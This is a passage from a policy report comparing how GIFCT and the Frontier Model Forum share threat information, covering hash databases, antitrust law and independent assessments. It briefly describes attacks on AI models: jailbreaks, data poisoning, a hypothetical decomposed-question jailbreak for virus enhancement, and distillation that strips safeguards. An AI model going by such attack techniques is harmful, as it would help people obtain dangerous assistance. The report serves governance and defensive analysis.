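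GIFCT's members could reply that they are private companies and may refuse to publish whatever they choose. They could add that hash matching is narrower than software that predicts whether a new post is extremist, because it looks only for files that a member has already judged. This second reply is persuasive for an attacker's video of a murder, although a news outlet may have good reason to show part of it. It is weaker for glorification, where the same footage can be propaganda in one post and evidence in another. The filter applies the first company's judgement of one post, made in context, to later posts that nobody has yet seen.

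The point about private companies is also less convincing if a government made the original complaint. CDT asked what would happen if a police unit reported a video to one company, which removed it and then shared its hash. The informal pressure the fifteen rights groups had warned about would then affect many services at once. GIFCT's assurance that governments have no access to the database does not rule this out, because an official can approach a member instead.

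Human review answers part of Llansó's objection, depending on when it happens. A match works as a warning if the service lets the post appear while someone checks it, but as a prior restraint if the service holds the post back until the check is complete or blocks it outright. GIFCT leaves this choice to its members, and its last two annual reports don't describe what each member does.

### Removals that nobody sees

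Svea Windwehr and Jillian York made a related argument in "One Database to Rule Them All", a 2020 article on EFF's *Deeplinks Blog*. They called the arrangement an "invisible content cartel" and were especially worried that it would restrict some communities' freedom of expression much more than others'.

Mistakes in the database could harm people who document wars, since their footage often shows the same fighters, weapons and flags as propaganda does. Douek notes that YouTube had deleted more than 100,000 videos belonging to the Syrian Archive. There is no evidence here that shared hashes caused those deletions. But if a company added the hash of such a video by mistake, other members might remove the video too, and a researcher or prosecutor who needed the footage might never learn that it had existed.

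GIFCT often defends its system on privacy grounds. Members share hashes without user data, so a journalist who uploads an ISIS video for a report is not added to a shared list of suspects. This protection is valuable because a database of people who posted extremist material would be far more dangerous than a database of the material.

A company could tell only the person who uploaded a video that a shared hash had prompted its removal, without revealing anything about anybody else, so privacy does not explain why users can't learn the reason for a removal. GIFCT's membership rules require companies to have an appeals process, but users could argue their case much better if they knew they were disputing another company's label.

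GIFCT has added one opportunity for outside questioning, a debriefing after each Perpetrator Content Incident where governments and civil society groups can ask why it activated the framework and what members did. But these debriefings cover only the incidents that trigger hash sharing, and about 87 per cent of the hashes in the database at the end of 2025 had no label for a specific attack.

### Why GIFCT can't simply publish the contents

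If GIFCT published the original files, it would create a public archive of murders and propaganda, which would distress victims' families and give attackers the audience they wanted. Publication would also be illegal in some places, such as New Zealand, where possessing the Christchurch attacker's video is an offence. GIFCT could not publish a complete archive anyway, because it does not hold the originals and members have deleted some of them.

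Publishing only the hashes would be less harmful but would still help people evade them. Douek notes that Facebook has released its matching software publicly. An extremist with the full list could therefore test a video privately, crop or recolour it until it no longer matched, and then upload it everywhere at once. Without the list, they have to test each version on a real service and risk losing their account. Somebody could also use the list to make a harmless-looking image that matches a banned one and trick companies into removing it.

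There may also be a small privacy risk. GIFCT described hashes as "extremely difficult to reverse-engineer" in its report for 2024, but said in its report for 2025 that they "cannot be reverse-engineered." The earlier wording is safer for perceptual hashes, because a 256-bit code preserves a rough pattern of light and dark, though it is far too short to store a detailed photograph.

Naming the company that added each hash would make it easier to hold that company responsible. But it would also show extremist groups which services had detected them, and companies might be reluctant to contribute if they expected lawsuits or political attacks over individual decisions.

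These are good reasons not to put the whole database online, but they justify much less secrecy than GIFCT maintains. An extremist could not evade detection by learning that 3 per cent of a sample of labels were wrong, or that members had rejected a fifth of their matches. These risks also would not arise if a few outside reviewers examined a sample of the original files in confidence, as the fifteen rights groups in effect requested when they called for an audit in 2020.

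## What Frontier Model Forum members tell each other and the public

GIFCT's members exchange codes for files that one of them has already judged, while FMF members warn each other about weaknesses in AI models, people who might exploit them, and abilities that could make a model dangerous. All FMF members signed an agreement covering these warnings in March 2025. The FMF has described the agreement several times but has not published its text.

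### What the agreement covers

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the companies can share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from);
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including details of who may be responsible and how they operate;
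- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help develop biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

Sharing under the agreement is voluntary and limited to members. Before the companies signed it, the FMF had already alerted researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had found. But anyone could read those publications, so the agreement matters most for findings that a company doesn't want to make public.

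Recipients may use shared information only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), which include improving safeguards, designing tests and preparing for incidents. For example, a company that learned of a flaw in a competitor's model could check its own model for the same flaw, but could not use the information to win over the competitor's customers. The FMF has not explained what would happen to a company that broke this rule.

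### One dangerous finding, step by step

Suppose a tester at one member company discovers that the company's model will explain how to make a virus more contagious if the question is split into harmless-looking parts. The tester suspects the trick also works on competitors' models. The table shows where the finding goes next.

| Step | What the FMF has made public | What it has left unspecified |
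|---|---|---|
| The company decides whether the finding qualifies | The agreement covers jailbreaks | How serious a flaw must be, and who decides |
| It decides whether to warn the others | Sharing is voluntary | Whether it must record or explain a decision to stay silent |
| It sends the warning | The FMF has built a secure, confidential system | Any deadline, the detail required, and whether FMF staff see the warning |
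| Other members receive it | Only members take part in the pilot | Whether the sender can leave out a particular rival |
| They act on it | There are nine permitted uses | Whether they must test their models, fix the flaw or report back |
| Someone warns governments or other developers | The FMF is exploring wider sharing | Who would do this, and when |
| The public learns what happened | The FMF calls its first-year results "promising" | The number of warnings, the response times and the failures |

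The gap at the second step is the most serious because a company has reasons not to warn the others. A warning reveals an embarrassing flaw to five competitors, who get most of the benefit, and it could cause legal trouble if it leaked. But the other five may share their own warnings in return, and a disaster involving any company's model would probably bring stricter rules for all six. These incentives may be enough to persuade a company to speak up in most cases, but they are least likely to work when the warning would expose what an unreleased model can do.

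Membership also limits who receives the warning. Schnabel and Crane, writing in Just Security in August 2026, pointed out that the FMF's members do not include SpaceXAI or any startups or smaller companies. If the jailbreak worked on these companies' models, they would depend on one of the six members choosing to tell them. The FMF announced in February 2026 that it would test sharing information with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May.

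Governments are not part of the agreement either, although many developers have their own voluntary arrangements with the US government. The FMF distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority, usually because the law requires it. It argues that sharing a warning with other companies should not trigger a duty to report, because that duty would lead companies to share less.

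This concern is reasonable, but it doesn't justify keeping the public uninformed. The FMF itself points to aviation as an industry to learn from. American pilots can report their mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA, which publishes the reports with identifying details removed.

### What members have shared so far

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, questions that could have a harmless or a dangerous purpose. In May, the FMF credited the sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

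Neither account includes a number or describes a case. The claims are plausible, but an outsider cannot tell how many warnings members have exchanged. In the legal paper *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) noted that there were very few public details about how the sharing works. The FMF has since published the list of permitted uses, but its page *FMF Information Sharing* links to only three items from the first 14 months: the announcement, the February update and the May brief.

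A contributor to an online discussion, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, complained that without the full text no outsider could tell how the agreement would be enforced, "if at all". The contributor also saw an advantage in a private channel, because a company's lawyers and press officers might let it share safety research with rivals that they would never let it publish. They may be right, but the channel could also make it easier for companies to publish less. University researchers would then lose access to work they might have checked or improved.

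The best-documented use of the agreement concerns attempts to copy members' models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies often distill their own models, but the practice is called "adversarial" when an outsider does it on a large scale against the owner's terms of service. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect such attempts.

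Six weeks before that report, the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) had explained that copying is a safety problem because the student model can acquire the teacher model's abilities without its safety measures. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that once somebody releases such a copy openly, malicious users can exploit it without worrying about safeguards.

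The danger from distillation is real, but copied models also threaten the members' revenue, so cooperation against distillation is weak evidence of how members behave when a warning would harm their own interests. A better test would be whether a company told its rivals about a serious flaw in its own new model during launch week. No public record shows whether that has ever happened.

### What competition law lets rivals discuss

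Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, treats agreements between rival companies with suspicion. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead explains that courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, whatever the reasons for them. They assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms.

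Exchanging information can also cause trouble, because rivals who know each other's plans can coordinate without a formal deal. The table applies Felstead's analysis to some steps a developer might take after a dangerous finding.

| Action | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Describe a jailbreak and how to block it | Low |
| Describe a dangerous ability of an unreleased model | Higher, especially if it reveals a launch date or product plans |
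| Delay its own model after a warning, without any agreement | Low |
| Agree with rivals that they will all delay | High, because a court may see a restriction of output |
| Agree on a minimum price for safer models, to pay for safety research | Very high, whatever the motive |
| Delay because a law requires it | None |

Felstead thinks that courts would probably uphold most safety cooperation, but that the uncertainty deters companies anyway. Customers and competitors can sue, as can the government, and successful plaintiffs can generally recover three times their losses. A 1993 law gives some protection to joint research and would probably cover companies that design safety tests together. But in December 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

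The fear of lawsuits has some basis. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a case in which the plaintiffs allege that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development. This unproven claim doesn't concern sharing information about threats, but a company lawyer is still likely to think of it when an engineer asks permission to call a competitor.

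Schnabel and Crane blame this kind of fear for the lack of a coordinated response to distillation. Their account and Bloomberg's report could both be true despite the apparent conflict, because companies may tell each other what distillation attempts look like and still hesitate to act together. If they all agreed to refuse the same customer, for example, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott.

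Clearer official advice may be coming. Bloomberg's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026) describes a public consultation on new guidelines. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the Justice Department said in July it would resume "business review letters", in which it tells companies how it views a proposed arrangement. Schnabel and Crane object that such reviews often take months, which is too slow in an emergency. But the FMF's agreement is a standing arrangement, so its members could request one letter about the rules instead of a new one for each jailbreak.

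Some legislators want to go further and exempt certain exchanges from antitrust law. Felstead had recommended such an exemption, modelled on a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats. A bipartisan bill would let AI companies share information about specified security risks, including the theft and distillation of American models, according to a summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026). Price-fixing and boycotts would remain illegal, and companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. Google backed the bill in a statement released by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026).

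The best argument for the bill comes from Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who argued in a statement released by Senator Adam Schiff's office that companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent" about threats. But an exemption only permits companies to share information and would not help anyone find out that a company had kept quiet.

AI companies have also asked for permission to slow down together, and this request has met much more resistance. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. "Moat-digging" means protecting a business from competitors, and Hanley and Rao (2026) likewise dismiss the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal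 exemption for coordinated slowdowns, though many wanted official guidance.

One of these experts warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a professional engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety.

These objections apply much less to sharing a jailbreak, which lets companies fix their products without selling fewer of them. But the two issues can overlap. Representative Bob Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), an earlier proposal, would have protected both the exchange of security information and some strategies that reduce risk through delay.

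FMF members tell the public very little, and competition law does not explain why. The law gives them good reason to keep prices and launch plans out of their conversations, but publishing the number of warnings each year, or how long recipients typically take to fix a flaw, would not help them collude. It might even reassure regulators who wonder what the six rivals discuss in private.

### What the FMF publishes

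By September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs, five technical reports and five responses to US government consultations. At least five of the briefs deal with biological risks, and others cover cyber defence, the security of AI agents and how to measure the computing power used in training. Four of the technical reports, from 2025, cover dangerous capabilities, the thresholds at which developers should act, safeguards and third-party assessments. The fifth, from February 2026, covers cyber risks.

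These documents can help people outside the FMF. A small developer can learn how larger companies approach a test, and an official can learn the vocabulary before drafting a rule. The May 2026 brief usefully distinguishes sharing a warning from reporting an incident and from responding to one. But it advises institutions to define reportable incidents precisely and to allow enough time for analysis, without proposing a definition or a number of days. Almost any company would meet advice this general, so the brief is of little use for judging whether a member is doing well.

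No published FMF rule requires members to follow the briefs or reports. Members must meet the membership conditions and may use shared information only in permitted ways. But a member could disregard every recommendation and never send a warning without breaking any rule the FMF has disclosed, as long as it took part in other activities. A recommendation could become binding if a legislature or regulator adopted it, or if companies wrote it into their contracts.

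Meserole testified to the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures. He then advised policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels", and to clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. This may be good advice, and he gave it openly, but his organisation already runs one of those channels and would benefit from the clarification.

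### The AI Safety Fund

The FMF's four founding companies announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to support independent research on the risks of frontier models. It started with more than $10 million, at least twice what the FMF received in its first two years. The companies contributed alongside the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The announcement did not break the total down by donor.

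At the launch, the companies chose the Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, to administer the money. An advisory committee would include outside experts, experts from AI companies and experienced grantmakers. This sensibly put some distance between the companies and the researchers, but company experts could still advise on which studies of their own industry to fund. The arrangement also protects researchers only while the administrator stays in place and makes the final decisions.

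The FMF published news of a first round of grants in April 2024, grants for biological risks in June 2025 and new grantees in December 2025. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that the FMF had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations. The Fund has committed about as much as its original budget if all of that money came from it.

The Fund gives outsiders a role that the information-sharing agreement does not, since a university team with a grant can test a model and find something its developer missed. How independent the results are depends on the terms of the grant. Researchers need to be able to publish unwelcome findings without a company's approval, and those studying unreleased models also need a company to give them access. A team that hopes for a second grant may still avoid the most awkward questions, so it would help if the Fund published its selection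 criteria, grant terms and reasons for its choices.

### Who pays for secrecy

Secrecy at GIFCT mainly harms people who want to speak, while secrecy at the FMF mainly harms members of the public who may never use an AI model. People whose posts are removed because of a wrong hash can at least see that the posts have gone. The people harmed when a developer withholds a warning are much harder to identify. If one developer keeps quiet about a jailbreak and a criminal later uses it on another developer's model to attack a hospital, the patients have no reason to suspect that anyone knew about the flaw, so they cannot challenge the decision to withhold the warning.

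The FMF's agreement could also harm individuals, much as a wrong hash does. Its "threats" category includes information about potential attackers, and one of the nine permitted uses is building profiles of them. A researcher who sends thousands of unusual prompts to test a model's safety could look like someone trying to copy it. If one company named her as a threat, the other five might each close her account. GIFCT keeps users' identities out of its database, partly to prevent this kind of harm. The FMF has not disclosed whether its members have a similar rule, or how a wrongly suspected customer could clear her name.

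## Human rights assessment, transparency reports and evidence of members' conduct

GIFCT has paid an outside organisation to examine how its work affects people's rights. The FMF has no known equivalent, though outside researchers have graded its members. The value of a report or review depends largely on who controls it. An organisation that reports on itself chooses both the facts and the wording. If it commissions a review, the reviewer reaches the conclusions, but the organisation still agrees the scope and supplies much of the evidence. Reviewers it does not control can ask whatever they like, but they often have only public documents to work from.

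### How BSR assessed GIFCT

Rasmussen committed GIFCT to a human rights impact assessment in the autumn of 2020, a few months after becoming its director, and BSR carried it out between December 2020 and May 2021. *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021) measured GIFCT against the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It covered 35 questions under nine themes, from the hash-sharing database to the make-up of the board. Besides GIFCT's members, BSR consulted about 40 people and organisations, including victims of terrorism and people harmed by excessive removal of content, and withheld the names so that people could speak candidly.

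GIFCT paid for BSR's human rights assessment, but BSR kept editorial control and told GIFCT that a board of four founding companies could not last.

The study's scope limited it more than its funding did. BSR assessed GIFCT, not its member companies, and looked mainly at future risks. In an endnote, Allison-Hope and colleagues say they did not investigate any specific case in which the database might have led to excessive removals. They knew that companies had removed too much content, but not whether shared hashes were the cause. Some readers of a draft also asked for an examination of the two attacks for which GIFCT had by then activated its emergency protocol. The researchers agreed that someone should do this, but they did not have time.

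In 2020, the fifteen rights groups asked for an audit of the database as well as an assessment, but they got only the assessment. It identified ways the database could harm people but did not establish how often it did.

BSR was also close to the organisation it was assessing. GIFCT was rewriting its strategy during the assessment and used BSR's ideas as they emerged, and BSR later worked with GIFCT's applicants and members. Nothing suggests that this closeness softened the 2021 findings, and advice before a decision is more useful than criticism afterwards. But BSR would now be a poor choice for a second assessment, because it would partly be judging its own work.

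### What BSR found

BSR found that GIFCT affects the rights of both victims of terrorism and victims of efforts to fight it. It described GIFCT as "one step removed" from most of the harm, because the companies, not GIFCT, remove posts. It still concluded that GIFCT should keep checking for harm, since GIFCT's tools influence what the companies do.

Government lists of terrorist groups were a particular concern because they name Islamist groups disproportionately, so a database built on such a list could discriminate against Muslims. BSR recommended defining terrorist content by behaviour more than by group. It expected a shared definition to help small companies that have no policy team and to make it easier to resist governments that define terrorism too broadly.

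BSR's interviews with smaller companies "did not always support" CDT's prediction that such companies would block every match without reviewing it. This evidence is weak, because the companies were describing their own practices and BSR gave no numbers, but it is a reason not to treat the prediction as established.

The people BSR consulted disagreed about whether outsiders should have votes on GIFCT's board. Some thought this would make GIFCT more accountable. Others feared that the companies would "capture" any campaigner who joined the board, and preferred a stronger advisory committee. BSR thought that a board shared between companies and outsiders worked best for goals like GIFCT's. It recommended a review after two years to consider giving half the votes to companies, half to civil society and academics, and none to governments.

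BSR's most detailed recommendations concerned the database. It wanted a person to check every item before a company added its hash, and ideally two people, with a senior colleague's approval. If enough members disputed a hash, the database would automatically block it until GIFCT had investigated. Outsiders would check each year whether the entries followed the inclusion rules, and could challenge and remove those that did not. Governments would still be unable to add hashes. If a member added an item that a government had recommended, a label would name the government, and GIFCT would publish the number of such requests.

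BSR also proposed limiting what new members could do. A company would spend its first year as an observer, without access to the database. It might then become an associate, which could use the hashes but not add any, or a full member. A company that persistently added unsuitable material could lose its status after repeated warnings. These limits would have let GIFCT admit companies from countries with intrusive governments without giving those governments an indirect way to add hashes.

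### What GIFCT did with the recommendations

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* (2021) summarises the study, which made 47 recommendations. GIFCT published the full study and a reply from its director on 20 July 2021. The reply, *HRIA Response Letter by Nick Rasmussen* (2021), describes some recommendations as already under way and lists 24 for progress within six to 12 months and ten for the longer term.

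The table follows the main recommendations through that letter and GIFCT's later publications. "Unknown" means that GIFCT's public documents do not settle the matter.

| BSR's recommendation | Timetable in July 2021 | What followed | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a human rights policy | 6–12 months | The board approved one in November 2022 | Adopted |
| Check continually for harm to human rights | 6–12 months | GIFCT added a "comprehensive" framework in May 2026 | Adopted late |
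| Strengthen and publish human rights criteria for members | Under way | Members must commit to the UN principles, but the criteria do not require a yearly account of how they use GIFCT's tools | Partly adopted |
| Recruit companies from outside the US | 6–12 months | GIFCT has grown to 44 members, including French, Polish and New Zealand services | Adopted |
| Create tiers of membership and a way to expel members | 6–12 months | GIFCT created tiers for donations; its published criteria describe none for access to the database | Unknown |
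| Make a person review each item before a member adds its hash | Longer term | GIFCT has published no such requirement | Unknown |
| Arrange yearly outside checks of the hashes | Longer term | A research centre led a review of the database in 2024, but GIFCT has published no yearly check of entries | Not adopted |
| Make members publish figures on their use of the database | Longer term | Members must publish transparency reports, but the criteria do not mention these figures | Not adopted |
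| Have the board answer its advisers formally and in public | 6–12 months | The board must answer but need not publish its answer | Partly adopted |
| Have the advisers publish a yearly statement | 6–12 months | GIFCT's website had reports for 2023 and 2024 by August 2026, but none for 2025 | Partly adopted |
| Publish minutes of board and committee meetings | 6–12 months, as summaries | The board and the committee send each other summaries | Partly adopted |
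| Invite governments from more regions to advise | 6–12 months | By August 2026 none came from Africa, Asia or Latin America | Not adopted |
| Review whether outsiders should share the board's votes | Longer term | The board added elected seats for companies, and outsiders still have no vote | Review unknown; votes not adopted |
| Review each emergency response and publish figures | Under way | GIFCT publishes figures and holds debriefings, but does not report how many posts members removed | Partly adopted |

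GIFCT has mostly adopted the recommendations it could carry out by writing a policy or recruiting members. It has done much less about those that would let outsiders see what companies do with the database. In the July 2021 letter, Rasmussen had already put human review, outside checks, researchers' access and disclosure by members in the longer-term group, and promised only to explore them "in earnest". He placed the plan to develop figures on the use of the database in both the six-to-12-month group and the longer-term one, so it was unclear when to expect them.

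Some of the delay is defensible. Allison-Hope and colleagues had suggested a plan lasting three to five years because GIFCT was young and small. They also warned that thorough outside checks might have to wait until the law allowed companies to keep the material they removed. But they offered a quicker option that needed no new archive: comparing the hashes with Tech Against Terrorism's collection of known terrorist content. This could have confirmed many correct entries, but it could not have identified the wrong ones, because an entry missing from the collection might be either a mistake or new propaganda.

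BSR's advice to include a greater variety of governments was difficult to follow, because BSR thought it would probably mean admitting governments from outside the Freedom Online Coalition. When GIFCT published its policy, it instead listed coalition membership among its human rights safeguards (GIFCT, 2022). That was reasonable, given how much the rights groups feared government pressure. But the membership rule does not explain why the range of governments narrowed, since Ghana had sat on the committee while the same rule applied.

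As another safeguard, the 2022 policy gave civil society a majority on the advisory committee. According to GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025), the committee then had ten members from civil society, two from international organisations and eight from governments. Ten out of 20 is half, not a majority, unless the committee left its chair out of the count. GIFCT deserves credit for publishing both documents, without which readers could not have found this apparent discrepancy, but nobody outside GIFCT was responsible for comparing them.

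GIFCT's *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (2026) promises several things that BSR had wanted, including ways to assess how technical tools affect human rights and figures on how well those tools work. The new framework relies on the advisory committee for oversight, but six months later GIFCT announced what seems to be the committee's replacement.

GIFCT was also preparing a report on the five years since BSR, an outside organisation, assessed it in 2021. In the report, GIFCT itself would judge how far it had followed BSR's advice and whether it had dealt with the problems BSR found. Under the same announcement, the services that BSR had helped to provide moved into GIFCT.

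### What the transparency reports leave out

GIFCT has published a transparency report every year for seven years. The latest, for 2025, gives the size of the database, the types of file and label in it, the services that use it and the number of emergency activations. This information is useful, and GIFCT mentions no legal duty to publish it. But the report provides openness rather than accountability in Bovens's sense, because nobody outside GIFCT has a right to question it.

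The reports include some outside views. In a page of the report for 2024, Hassan wrote that it was "troubling" to see governments, civil society and the technology industry avoid bold decisions. Her criticism covered the whole field, however, and she praised GIFCT's own work that year as "critical". The report contains no independent check of its figures.

Even clear totals can be hard to interpret. According to the summary of the 2024 report, GIFCT and its members activated the incident framework seven times that year, but in the same report the board's chair counted four uses of "formal incident-response mechanisms". She probably meant the four activations that allowed members to share hashes, but readers have to work that out. The number of distinct items in the database rose by 38,000 in 2024, even though members' deletions reduced the total number of hashes. Allison-Hope and colleagues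 had warned that a rise or fall in such figures is neither good nor bad in itself, and had asked GIFCT to explain the reasons for it.

GIFCT now gives more detail after emergencies. It reported that members added about 6,681 visually distinct items to the database during an activation that lasted almost 32 hours on 16 and 17 December 2025. The figure shows how hard people tried to get altered copies past the filters, but not how many copies got through, how long they stayed up, or how many news reports members removed by mistake.

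To judge whether the database is accurate, an outsider would need at least:

- the share of a random sample of entries that break the inclusion rules;
- the number of uploads that match each type of entry;
- the share of matches that members leave online after review;
- the number of people who appeal, and how many succeed;
- the number of hashes that members delete because they were wrong.

The chapter on hash sharing in the 2024 report contains none of these, though BSR had suggested most of them in 2021. The 2025 report still doesn't give an error rate or the share of matches left online.

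A sample would not be difficult to design. Suppose reviewers chose 1,000 of the 408,000 distinct items at random, checked the original files and found 30 that did not belong. The estimated error rate would be 3 per cent, plus or minus about one percentage point. That would mean roughly 12,000 wrong items in the whole database, and very probably between 8,000 and 17,000. Reviewers could sample only items whose originals still existed, so the estimate might not hold for older material.

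The error rate alone could mislead, because some hashes match far more uploads than others. Suppose 1,000 entries produce 20,000 matches in a year and ten of the entries are wrong. If nine of those never match anything and the tenth is a popular news clip with 5,000 matches, only 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, but they cause 25 per cent of the matches. An outsider therefore needs to know both how many entries are correct and how often members use them. The companies alone hold most of this information, so BSR wanted GIFCT to make them publish it.

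### The complaint that GIFCT demands too little

The Counter Extremism Project criticises GIFCT from the opposite direction, arguing that it has failed to set clear standards for what its members must remove. A member that found a copy of an attacker's video could apparently leave it online without breaking any GIFCT rule, provided its own policies allowed the video. To people who think platforms tolerate too much extremism, GIFCT looks like a way for companies to appear active, because it shares hashes but leaves decisions about removal to its members.

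A binding standard would have a drawback, though. BSR could describe GIFCT as one step removed from harm only because members make their own decisions. If GIFCT ordered them to remove every match, it would be directly responsible for every mistake that spread from one company to the rest.

The Counter Extremism Project's argument is strongest for footage that attackers film themselves, because members already agree that it is dangerous and copies spread within minutes. GIFCT could require members to decide how to handle matches to such footage within a fixed time, with an exception for journalism, and leave disputed categories such as glorification to each company. It could also require members to report how long they took, which would be useful to both sets of critics.

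### The FMF has no comparable assessment

No outside organisation appears to have published an assessment of the FMF like the one BSR wrote about GIFCT. The FMF's annual report and its updates on information sharing describe its work, but the FMF wrote them itself.

The FMF supports outside evaluation of AI models through its membership rules and the AI Safety Fund. But outsiders cannot learn from this whether its members warn each other about dangerous flaws, or whether its recommendations have changed what any member does.

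An assessment of the FMF would need different evidence from BSR's. A reviewer could read the record of warnings in confidence, choose several serious flaws that members found in their models, and check who told whom and when. She could then publish the number of flaws and the typical delay without describing the flaws themselves. She would also have to look for flaws that a company never reported to the others, which would require access to the companies' internal records as well as the FMF's. The FMF could commission such a review, but only its members could give the reviewer access to their internal records.

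Outsiders have instead studied the companies individually, using information the companies publish. The FMF does not control these studies, but they assess its members, not the FMF itself.

### Did FMF members keep their promises to the White House?

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models before release, protect the models' weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and publish information about what the models could do. Nine more companies later made the same commitments.

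In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani examined whether the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They turned the commitments into detailed scoring criteria and graded each company on the behaviour it had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent.

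The six FMF members averaged 74.4 per cent and the ten other companies 40.7 per cent. The FMF's supporters could fairly cite this large gap as evidence that members take disclosure more seriously than their peers, but it does not show that joining the FMF made them behave better.

The members include some of the world's largest technology companies. They can afford specialists to write policies, test models and publish the results, and they might have done all this without the FMF. All six were also among the original seven signatories, so they had more time to act than companies that signed in September 2023 or, in Apple's case, July 2024. The seventh was Inflection AI, but Microsoft hired most of its staff in 2024, so there is no good comparison between members and non-members that signed on the same day.

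Admission to the FMF is also selective, since applicants must already publish safety guidelines and have reviews that can delay a release. Suppose that, before a consortium exists, five companies score 80 per cent and another five score 40. If the consortium admits only the first five, its members will lead non-members by 40 percentage points before it has done anything.

The commitments may also favour members. One was to create or join a forum in which companies develop shared safety standards. The FMF's founders announced the FMF five days after signing the commitments. A company could therefore earn credit for membership itself, even if the FMF didn't improve any safeguards.

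Finally, the study scored what companies disclosed, so a careful company that published little would do badly, and one with a good communications team might do better than its conduct deserved. On protecting model weights, for example, the average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Only ten of the companies were outside the FMF, so at least one member scored zero. That member may have had weak security, or strong security that it preferred not to describe to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

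Researchers could better test the FMF's influence by scoring what Amazon and Meta disclosed before they joined in 2024 and a year afterwards, then comparing the change with that at similar companies that did not join. Two companies are too few to settle the question, but a clear improvement at both would be better evidence than a single set of scores from 2025.

### How the companies' safety frameworks compare with an outside standard

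A second independent study covers developers' safety frameworks, a subject on which the FMF also works. These documents describe how a company will recognise dangerous capabilities in its models and what it will do about them. In December 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded the frameworks of 12 companies, including all six FMF members, on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

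The scores, including those of FMF members, ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. This is compatible with the members' average of 74.4 per cent in the White House study, because Wang and colleagues tested whether companies had kept their promises, some of which were modest, while Stelling and colleagues asked whether companies' plans would meet a demanding standard that the companies had not set for themselves.

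Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept or specified a capability level at which it would pause development. A developer could object, with some justification, that nobody can yet estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to set a numerical limit, and that a false number would be worse than none. But this objection does not apply to naming a capability that would trigger a pause.

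A company could score 52 per cent by adopting the best practices already in the 12 frameworks. This result matters most for the FMF, which has a mandate to identify best practices and whose 2025 technical reports cover much of the same ground as the frameworks. If its members had fully adopted the best of one another's methods, their scores would have been closer together and probably higher.

This is moderate evidence that the FMF had not yet done much to spread good practice among its members. But some of the best ideas may have come from companies outside it, and members may have had too little time to revise their frameworks after the 2025 reports. Stelling and colleagues also graded only documents, so a company with careful engineers but a vague framework would score lower than it should. To identify such companies, a reviewer would need inside access, like BSR had at GIFCT, and would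 also need to examine particular decisions, which BSR did not do.

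## Whether an industry body can hold authority over frontier AI safety

The FMF shares warnings and publishes advice, but neither is binding. Three of its members now want a body that would set safety standards for the most advanced models and decide who is qualified to audit them. That body would have more authority than the FMF, because developers, officials and the public would have to rely on judgements they mostly could not check. Some of the best evidence on whether an industry can hold such authority over itself comes from chemical plants.

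### The argument for industry bodies

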